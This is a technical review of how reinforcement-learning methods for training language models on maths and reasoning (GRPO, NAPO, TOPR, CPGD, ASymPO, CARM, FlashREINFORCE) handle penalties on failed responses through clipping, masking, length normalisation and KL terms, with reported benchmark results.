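Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, penalise some failures more than others. They found that when a model was about to solve a problem for the first time, its failed attempts tended to be less certain near the beginning. They measure this by dividing the average exponential of token entropy over the first 20% of the response by the average over the whole response.

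Their method, negative-augmented policy optimisation (NAPO), leaves groups with at least one success unchanged. In an all-wrong group, it rescales this ratio to run from 0 to 1 and uses the result as the size of the penalty, so the failure with the highest ratio gets −1 and the one with the lowest gets no penalty. Oddly, the most promising failures receive the largest penalties, whereas the method of Liang, Lu and colleagues penalises near misses less. Zhu, Liu and colleagues argue that a penalty is more likely to move an uncertain model towards something useful, because the model still has plausible alternatives.

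They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on hard problems. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Test set | GRPO, pass@1 | NAPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@256 | NAPO, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 73.5 | 71.4 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Math-Beyond | 13.4 | 13.5 | 33.7 | 35.9 |

NAPO improved pass@256 on three of the four sets, though the gains on the two AIME sets were only three and two problems. It made little consistent difference on the first attempt. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the results were mixed, and performance on AIME 2025 got worse. The researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

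In a control experiment, every answer in an all-wrong group received the same penalty of −0.1. The model's first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 was 20 percentage points lower than with NAPO. At roughly 10%, it was barely above the 9% it scored before training, while GRPO reached 28%. A uniform penalty of −1 also did much worse than NAPO.

This seems to contradict the success of AVSPO, which penalises all-wrong groups uniformly and more heavily. Problem difficulty may explain the difference. On medium problems, some all-wrong groups are just bad luck. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time still fails all eight attempts about 6% of the time, and penalties on those failures are fairly informative. The NAPO problems were harder, with an initial success rate below 20%, so more of the penalties would have moved probability from one wrong answer to another. Xiong and colleagues' finding that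 leaving out all-wrong prompts helps also fits this explanation.

### Dividing by response length

GRPO usually averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Each token of a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore gets a weight of −0.002 if the answer has 500 tokens, but only −0.0002 if it has 5,000. As a result, training discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and favours short correct answers over long ones. The Dr. GRPO paper identified this bias and removed the division by length. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), the Dr. GRPO paper argues that training only on correct answers tends to shorten responses, and training only on wrong answers tends to lengthen them.

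Wrong answers are often much longer to begin with. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that on MATH, two models' wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and their correct ones fewer than 3,000. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that including wrong answers in a simpler training method made outputs longer, with wrong answers growing disproportionately. Longer responses during training are therefore not reliable evidence that a model is learning to reason.

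It is less clear how much this bias matters in ordinary GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small there because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally in opposite directions. It finds the bias more pronounced in GSPO, a variant that calculates one importance ratio for the whole response.

Removing GRPO's division by answer length corrects the bias between tokens, but it also makes penalties stronger overall when wrong answers are longer than correct ones. Suppose a group has four correct answers of 3,000 tokens each and four wrong ones of 6,000, with advantages of +1 and −1. GRPO gives each token in a wrong answer half the weight of a token in a correct one, so the correct and wrong answers have equal total weight. DAPO weights every token equally, so the wrong answers have twice the total weight of the correct ones.

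This may be one reason the best choice depends on the model. When Liu, Liu and colleagues gave every token equal weight, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model learned faster and reached higher accuracy. For the version that had already had further training, averaging within each response worked better on most of the datasets.

PPO can also weaken the penalty on long wrong answers through generalised advantage estimation, its usual method of calculating advantages. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the final reward affects the advantages of earlier tokens. If the value model predicts 0 throughout and the final reward is −1, a token $k$ places before the end gets an advantage of $-\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the total size of these advantages is at most 20, however long the answer is. The average is about −0.2 for an answer of 100 tokens and −0.02 for one of 1,000, so a longer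 wrong answer has a lower average loss. A good value model would reduce this effect by lowering its prediction as soon as the answer goes wrong, which moves the penalty closer to the mistake.

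## How do clipping, down-weighting and masking limit the updates from penalised samples?

A developer can also limit the updates from negative advantages without changing the rewards or advantages. Besides clipping the updates, the developer can down-weight them by multiplying them by a number below 1, or mask a token or a whole response by removing it from the batch.

The table shows how strongly four algorithms penalise a sample with an advantage of −1 at different importance ratios. Each entry is the absolute value of the coefficient on the gradient of the log-probability. TOPR uses the ratio of the whole response, while the others use the ratio of a single token, here with a clip range of 0.2.

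| Importance ratio | PPO and GRPO | With dual clipping at 3 | CPGD, without its KL term | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Capping the penalty

Dual clipping closes the side that PPO and GRPO leave open by adding an upper limit $c$. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective becomes

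$$A_t\cdot\min\big(\max(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon),\;c\big).$$

With a limit of 3, a ratio of 10 and an advantage of −1, the objective is −3 instead of −10. The penalty grows with the ratio up to 3, but beyond that the objective is flat, so its gradient is zero and the token receives no penalty. Prime Intellect used the same kind of limit, which it called "two-sided clipping", to train the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 in 2025.

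In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested dual clipping with a limit of 3 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that handles images and text. They trained it on 15,616 mathematics problems with images and used no KL penalty towards a reference model. Under ordinary GRPO, the importance ratios became highly unstable and training collapsed partway through. Training stayed stable with dual clipping and otherwise identical settings.

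This is fairly direct evidence that large ratios on penalised tokens contributed to the collapse, although it comes from one model. In Liu and Chen's experiments, described earlier, a limit of 3 helped only a little, but GRPO had not collapsed even without the limit. The limit may matter mainly in runs that would otherwise become unstable.

Liu and colleagues object that dual clipping removes useful penalties, because it doesn't correct the tokens that have moved furthest in the wrong direction. They don't report benchmark scores for GRPO with dual clipping, so it is unclear how much this hurts performance.

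Their own algorithm, clipped policy gradient optimisation with policy drift (CPGD), replaces the ratio in the objective with its logarithm. For a negative advantage, the main term is

$$A_t\cdot\max\big(\ln\rho_t,\;\ln(1-\varepsilon)\big).$$

The gradient of $\ln\rho_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability, so a token with a ratio of 10 gets a penalty of the usual size instead of one ten times as large or none at all. CPGD also adds a KL term that discourages the model from moving far from the version that produced the batch.

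The table gives each model's average score over six benchmarks, divided benchmark by benchmark by the starting model's score.

| Training | Relative score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.06 |
| Policy gradient without ratios or clipping | 0.89 |
| Policy gradient with clipping | 1.11 |
| CPGD (clipping and the KL term) | 1.11 |
| CPGD with an added KL penalty towards the starting model | 1.05 |

Removing the ratios kept the training curves stable, but the model trained without clipping ended up worse than it began. Its responses shrank to almost nothing, sometimes just the opening reasoning tag, because such responses earned the reward for correct formatting. Clipping prevented this even though it affected only about 1% of tokens.

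### Shrinking the penalty on old failures

PPO's lower limit is a problem on old data, because a trainer who reuses the same responses for many updates soon runs out of penalised tokens above it. Le Roux and colleagues replace the hard stop with a gradual one in tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR). Its weight for a response $y$ with reward $R$ is

$$w(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R(y)\ge 0,\\[2pt] \min\!\left(\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},\,1\right) & \text{if } R(y)<0,\end{cases}$$

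where $\mu$ is the model that produced the response. A failure that the current model is half as likely to write gets half the penalty. As its probability approaches zero, so does the penalty, which gives the objective the upper bound that plain REINFORCE lacks on old failures.

TOPR keeps successes at full weight because multiplying their updates by the ratio would almost eliminate the reinforcement when the model has become unlikely to write a good response, which is when reinforcement is most useful. Le Roux and colleagues tested this by comparing TOPR with truncated importance sampling, which also weights successes by the capped ratio. When successes made up a small effective share of the data, penalties lowered the probability of good responses too, and only TOPR recovered. When that share was large, the two methods did equally well. Truncated importance sampling had a slightly higher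 peak accuracy, so TOPR may sacrifice a little performance for robustness.

The main tests used the set-up described earlier, in which Llama 3 trains on a fixed set of its own solutions to grade-school maths problems (the GSM8K benchmark), and a similar set-up on MATH. On GSM8K, PPO improved little because most of its data soon left the clipping range. DPO kept improving but remained well below TOPR. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the original model's first-attempt accuracy.

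Training on successes alone was stable but gave much lower accuracy. The failures helped most on questions that the model had rarely or never solved. Of the four methods compared on GSM8K, only TOPR greatly reduced the share of answers in the wrong format.

Le Roux and colleagues also trained over several rounds, drawing new samples in each. In one version, they drew 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. The method worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where the model produced few correct solutions.

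Training with TOPR also improved a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is correct, raising its accuracy on MATH solutions from 32.6% to 70.9%. Part of the gain came from learning the output format, since the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If unreadable verdicts counted as errors, accuracy on the readable verdicts rose from about 50% to 72%.

These solutions were at most 512 tokens long, and TOPR may behave quite differently on long chains of reasoning because its weight depends on the product of all the token ratios. If each token of a 200-token failure has become 2% less likely, the product is about 0.018, so the penalty has almost disappeared even though no token has come near PPO's limit. In a 5,000-token response, a drop of only 0.1% per token cuts the weight to 0.007.

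### When should the penalty start to shrink?

TOPR reduces a penalty as soon as the response is less likely than it was under the old model. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, set a threshold instead. They measure how remote a penalised sample is by $D=-\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which grows as the sample becomes less likely under the current model, and multiply its penalty by

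$$\omega(D)=\exp\!\left(-\lambda\,\frac{\max(0,\,D-\tau)}{c}\right).$$

The penalty keeps its full strength until $D$ passes the threshold $\tau$, then shrinks at a rate set by the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. With $\lambda=c=1$ and $\tau=2$, for example, the penalty begins to shrink when the probability falls below 0.135, and at a probability of 0.0135 it is a tenth of its full strength. TOPR's rule for failures is the special case in which $\lambda=c=1$ and $\tau$ is the response's negative log-probability under the old model.

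In their theory, the probability of a repeatedly penalised action falls exponentially without this control. With it, the penalty never quite stops but has less and less effect, and the probability eventually falls in proportion to $t^{-c/\lambda}$, where $t$ is the amount of training. If $\lambda=c$, ten times as much training makes the action about ten times less likely.

Huo and colleagues also work out where the model ends up if training repeats the same data without any control. Let $\kappa$ be the total weight of the penalties divided by the total weight of the reinforcement, $m_+$ the distribution that training on successes alone would reach, and $m_-$ the weighted distribution of the failures. For $\kappa<1$, the end point is

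$$m^*=m_+ +\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,(m_+-m_-),$$

provided that this is a valid distribution. Suppose $m_+$ gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $m_-$ gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With $\kappa=0.1$, the end point is about 0.64, 0.30 and 0.06. With $\kappa=0.2$, C's probability would have to be exactly zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so C's logit keeps falling without end. Penalties can therefore remove the stable end point even when reinforcement is five times as strong.

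GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so $\kappa=1$. In that case, repeated training on a fixed dataset without importance ratios has no stable end point. This agrees with the sharp threshold that Arnal and colleagues found for Asymmetric REINFORCE, where runs collapsed once the baseline reached the group mean.

The strongest experiments in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* used a simulated task with a continuous range of actions, not a language model. Removing the penalties on remote actions prevented collapse, but removing those on nearby actions did not. But the policy was a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, whose gradient grows without limit as an action becomes more remote. Language models use a softmax, whose gradient is bounded, so penalties on remote actions should do less damage per update.

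The language-model test used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, with a fixed set of correct solutions and wrong attempts. Here the method averages remoteness over tokens, so long responses don't lose their penalties just for being long. The table shows the share of puzzles for which at least one of eight answers was correct. For each method, the researchers picked the best setting from a small search with two runs per setting.

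| Treatment of penalties | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| No penalties | 14.0% |
| All penalties reduced by the same factor | 14.2% |
| Penalties reduced in proportion to 1/D | 13.6% |
| Penalties reduced in proportion to 1/D² | 14.5% |
| Exponential reduction | 15.7% |

In a separate comparison, Asymmetric REINFORCE and a variant of TOPR each solved 14.4%. Huo and colleagues caution that their variant, which fits its own reference model, is not a faithful reproduction of TOPR. All these differences are small, and the best treatment of penalties gained only 1.7 percentage points over leaving penalties out.

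### Reducing penalties without the old probabilities

TOPR needs the probability of the response under the model that wrote it. This can be awkward in asynchronous systems, because the sampling machines must store a probability for every token and track the model version. *ASymPO* proposes two methods that use only the current model's probabilities.

Scaled policy optimisation (SPO) multiplies every negative advantage by 0.2, which reduces $\kappa$ in the notation above from 1 to 0.2. Weighted-REINFORCE, which was designed for fresher samples, scales down the positive samples instead. With stale data, the risk of runaway penalties is a reason to give positive samples more weight than negative ones.

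Asymmetric-scale policy optimisation (ASymPO) divides each response's update by $S$, the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens under the current model. If a failure has become very unlikely, $S$ is large, so the penalty is small. The division also makes the terms for good and bad responses cancel exactly in the value of the loss.

Balancing the loss doesn't necessarily balance the gradients, which change the model. Suppose all tokens in a response have the same probability $p$. Without ASymPO's division by $-\ln p$, the push on each token's logit is $1-p$, which is 0.1 for $p=0.9$ and 0.9 for $p=0.1$. With the division, the push is $(1-p)/(-\ln p)$, which is 0.95 for $p=0.9$ and 0.39 for $p=0.1$. The division therefore makes ASymPO penalise confident failures much more heavily and unlikely ones less. At $p=0.0001$ the push is still 0.11, whereas TOPR's would be practically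 zero. ASymPO's gradient equals that of $A\ln S$, which has no lower limit for a negative advantage, although it falls extremely slowly.

The same division applies to successes, so an unlikely correct answer gets less reinforcement. TOPR avoids this by giving successes full weight.

The researchers trained three models on 4,000 MATH problems in an asynchronous system. Without any correction, training with the loss that used only current probabilities collapsed on all three. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

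| Method | Accuracy, Qwen 3 1.7B | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy, Qwen 3 4B | Pass@8, Qwen 3 1.7B | Pass@8, Llama 3.2 3B | Pass@8, Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 30.8% | 45.5% | 54.6% | 46.1% | 60.9% |
| SPO | 36.4% | 29.6% | 45.5% | 53.9% | 45.3% | 58.1% |
| ASymPO | 37.0% | 31.7% | 45.1% | 53.2% | 49.2% | 58.9% |

Both methods prevented the collapse, but neither was generally better than GRPO with its usual ratios and clipping. ASymPO's accuracy lead on Llama comes entirely from one set of 30 competition problems. The main benefit is a simpler system. A fixed factor of 0.2 achieved most of this, so on this evidence the adaptive weight adds little.

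### Dropping responses that have drifted too far

A mask makes an all-or-nothing decision. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model that the company DeepSeek released in 2025, was trained using GRPO with a mask on penalised responses. As Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, describe the rule, it averages the log-ratios of a response's tokens and applies a one-sided threshold if the advantage is negative. In symbols, the mask drops a response when

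$$A<0\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}>\delta .$$

The average is large when the current model is much less likely to write the response than the model that sampled it. Like TOPR, the rule therefore limits updates from old failures that the current model already avoids, and it always keeps successes. The veto in μ-GRPO also drops only penalised responses, but a single extremely unlikely token is enough to trigger it.

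Averaging the log-ratios can hide large changes. If one token has become ten times more likely and another ten times less likely, their log-ratios cancel and the average is zero. Zhang and colleagues propose cancellation-aware response masking (CARM), which averages the absolute values instead:

$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|\ln\rho_t\big| .$$

CARM keeps a response only if $e^{d}$ is at or below a threshold. A threshold of 1.02, for example, guarantees that at most 8.9% of the tokens in a kept response have ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.28.

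CARM masks drifted successes as well as drifted failures. To test whether this matters, Zhang and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 with the same score and threshold but masked only the penalised responses. The table gives accuracy on three years of AIME problems and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The last two rows come from the experiment on the sign of the advantage, where the standard mask's accuracy differs slightly from the main result.

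| Mask | AIME 2024–2026 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 38.5% |
| Individual tokens (IcePop) | 65.6% | 43.4% |
| Responses, by largest change at any token (TRM) | 74.0% | 45.0% |
| Responses, by average log-ratio | 74.0% | 44.5% |
| Responses, by average absolute log-ratio (CARM) | 77.5% | 51.2% |
| CARM, both signs, sign experiment | 75.63% | 50.58% |
| CARM, penalised responses only, sign experiment | 60.28% | 42.22% |

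Masking only penalised responses gave AIME accuracy about 15 points lower than masking both penalised and successful ones, and about ten points lower than using no mask. Drifted successes can't fully explain the lower accuracy, because they also stay in the batch when there is no mask.

A more likely cause is an imbalance between reinforcement and penalties. CARM dropped about 52% of responses in the main run with this model. If a mask removes roughly half the penalised responses and keeps every success, reinforcement outweighs penalties by about two to one. The trainer also averages the loss over only the remaining tokens, which strengthens the reinforcement further. Such a run would resemble training only on successes, which can quickly reduce the variety of a model's responses.

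The experiment therefore suggests that removing many penalties from one side of the batch can be harmful. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's rule is harmful, because that rule uses a different score and keeps the penalties on responses that have become more likely. With a loose threshold, the rule might remove so few penalties that the balance between rewarded and penalised samples barely changes.

### How much masking is enough?

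CARM's masking rate is high, and every masked response costs as much to generate as one that the trainer uses. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, got stable training while discarding far less. Their algorithm, developed at NVIDIA, samples one response per prompt and subtracts the average reward of the whole batch. It also drops any response, good or bad, that has drifted too far. If a sampled token had probability $p$ under the old model and has probability $q$ now, its drift is

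$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

and the mask applies a threshold to the average over the response. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 counts as 0.020, while a fall from 0.01 to 0.005 counts as only 0.002. CARM's score ranks these changes the other way round, at 0.22 and 0.69, because it looks only at the ratio.

Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a mask threshold of 0.003. The mask rejected 0.13% of responses, and training was stable for 4,000 updates. In a longer run with another model of that size, accuracy on two years of AIME problems reached 33.7% with a mask and 30.6% without it after about 5,900 updates, a difference that appeared only late in training. On a 30-billion-parameter model, runs with and without the mask were still close after 1,000 updates.

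A threshold that is too strict can itself cause training to collapse. In earlier runs, Hu and colleagues required the geometric mean of the token ratios to lie between 0.999 and 1.001. This requirement rejected up to 99% of the data, and training failed.

Removing every penalty can also lower scores sharply. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to solve mathematics problems with Python. With penalties, it averaged 36.2% on three benchmarks after 700 updates and called Python 3.3 times per response. When they dropped all the negative advantages and changed nothing else, it averaged 9.8% and stopped using Python. In the mathematics experiments without tools, the same change lowered GRPO's score by only 1.3 points.

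Hu and colleagues average the update within each response, which limits the weight of long failures. When they instead weighted every token equally, giving long failures more weight, average response length grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens within about 150 updates, and the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%.

### Should a mask remove tokens or whole responses?

Masking only the tokens that have drifted too far would discard less data, but two sets of experiments suggest that it can make training on old samples unstable. Hu and colleagues applied the same drift measure and a threshold of 0.001 either to whole responses or to individual tokens. The run that masked whole responses was stable for 2,160 updates. The run that masked individual tokens worked nearly as well at first, but collapsed by update 1,237. Its training reward fell from 0.18 to 0.01, and its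 entropy rose from 0.37 to 5.6.

This matches Tian and colleagues' finding that removing only the trigger tokens did not prevent collapse in another model, and it makes their explanation more convincing.

Token filters can also serve a different purpose, which is to protect good steps inside a failed response. One such method, Contrastive-REINFORCE with Negative Token Filtering, masks the high-probability tokens of failures so that training doesn't penalise text the model is already sure of. Hu and colleagues reproduce its published results:

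| Method | Responses per prompt | Five mathematics benchmarks | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16 for mathematics, 8 for ALFWorld | 36.3% | 78.6% | 76.8% |
| Contrastive-REINFORCE with token filtering | 1 | 35.3% | 90.5% | 86.3% |
| FlashREINFORCE | 1 | 38.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% |

The filtering method was much better than GRPO at ALFWorld's household tasks and slightly worse at mathematics. These results compare complete algorithms, so they don't isolate the filter's effect.

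The earlier findings on likely and rare tokens suggest that such a filter would have mixed results. The tokens it protects, which the model predicts confidently, have very small gradients anyway, and the remaining penalties fall on rarer tokens, which tends to lower entropy.

### What a KL penalty adds

Clipping and masking stop an update but don't reverse a change that has already gone too far. A KL penalty does, because its pull grows as the model moves away. CPGD's KL term, which measures drift from the model that produced the batch, contributes a gradient of

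$$-\alpha\,\min(\rho_t-1,\;c)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

for each token, where $\alpha$ is its strength and $c$ caps its size. It lowers the probability of a token that has become more likely and raises that of one that has become less likely, whatever the advantage. At a ratio of 10 it still pulls the token back, where dual clipping would give no gradient.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding a drift term to GRPO prevented the collapse, as did dual clipping. Adding the term to a policy gradient that already used clipping but had no ratios did not change the average score.

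Penalising divergence from a fixed reference model can also restore a stable end point. In Huo and colleagues' simplified model with Gaussian policies, this happens when the strength of the penalty exceeds the total weight of the negative updates minus that of the positive ones. If these weights are equal, as in GRPO, any positive strength is enough. But the distance from the reference to the end point is then inversely proportional to the strength, so with a weak penalty the end point may be very far away. This may help explain why the search agents described earlier collapsed despite a KL coefficient of 0.001.

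With the penalty, the trainer must keep the reference model in memory and run it on every response. The penalty also resists useful changes. Le Roux and colleagues say that it slows learning and adds another setting to tune, and they leave it out of TOPR.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Liu and colleagues added a reference penalty to CPGD, and the average relative score fell from 1.11 to 1.05. Nearly all of the difference comes from one benchmark, MathVision, where accuracy fell from 28.3% to 21.0%. The model with the penalty did slightly better on two of the other five benchmarks, although Liu and colleagues describe the harm as consistent.

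### What laboratories report using

Several laboratories describe using these methods in large models. DeepSeek's mask and INTELLECT-2's two-sided clipping, for example, show that training at scale can succeed with these safeguards. Such reports are weaker evidence than a comparison in which only the safeguard changes, because they don't show how training would have gone without it.

Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA recommend a drift threshold of 0.05 as a general default. They adopted it in preliminary work on computer-use tasks with a model called Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, and say it has been reliable in most settings since. Their published ablations used thresholds 5 to 50 times stricter, so those results don't directly support the default.

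Ant Group's Ling team used IcePop's token filter to train a trillion-parameter reasoning model, but the filter had mixed results in Zhang and colleagues' controlled tests on smaller models. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, it improved programming but gave worse mathematics results than training without a mask. On the 4-billion-parameter version, it lowered the average mathematics score from 43.7% to 36.9%. The Ling team's training run and these tests differ in scale, data and the amount of drift, so a filter that suits one may not suit the other.
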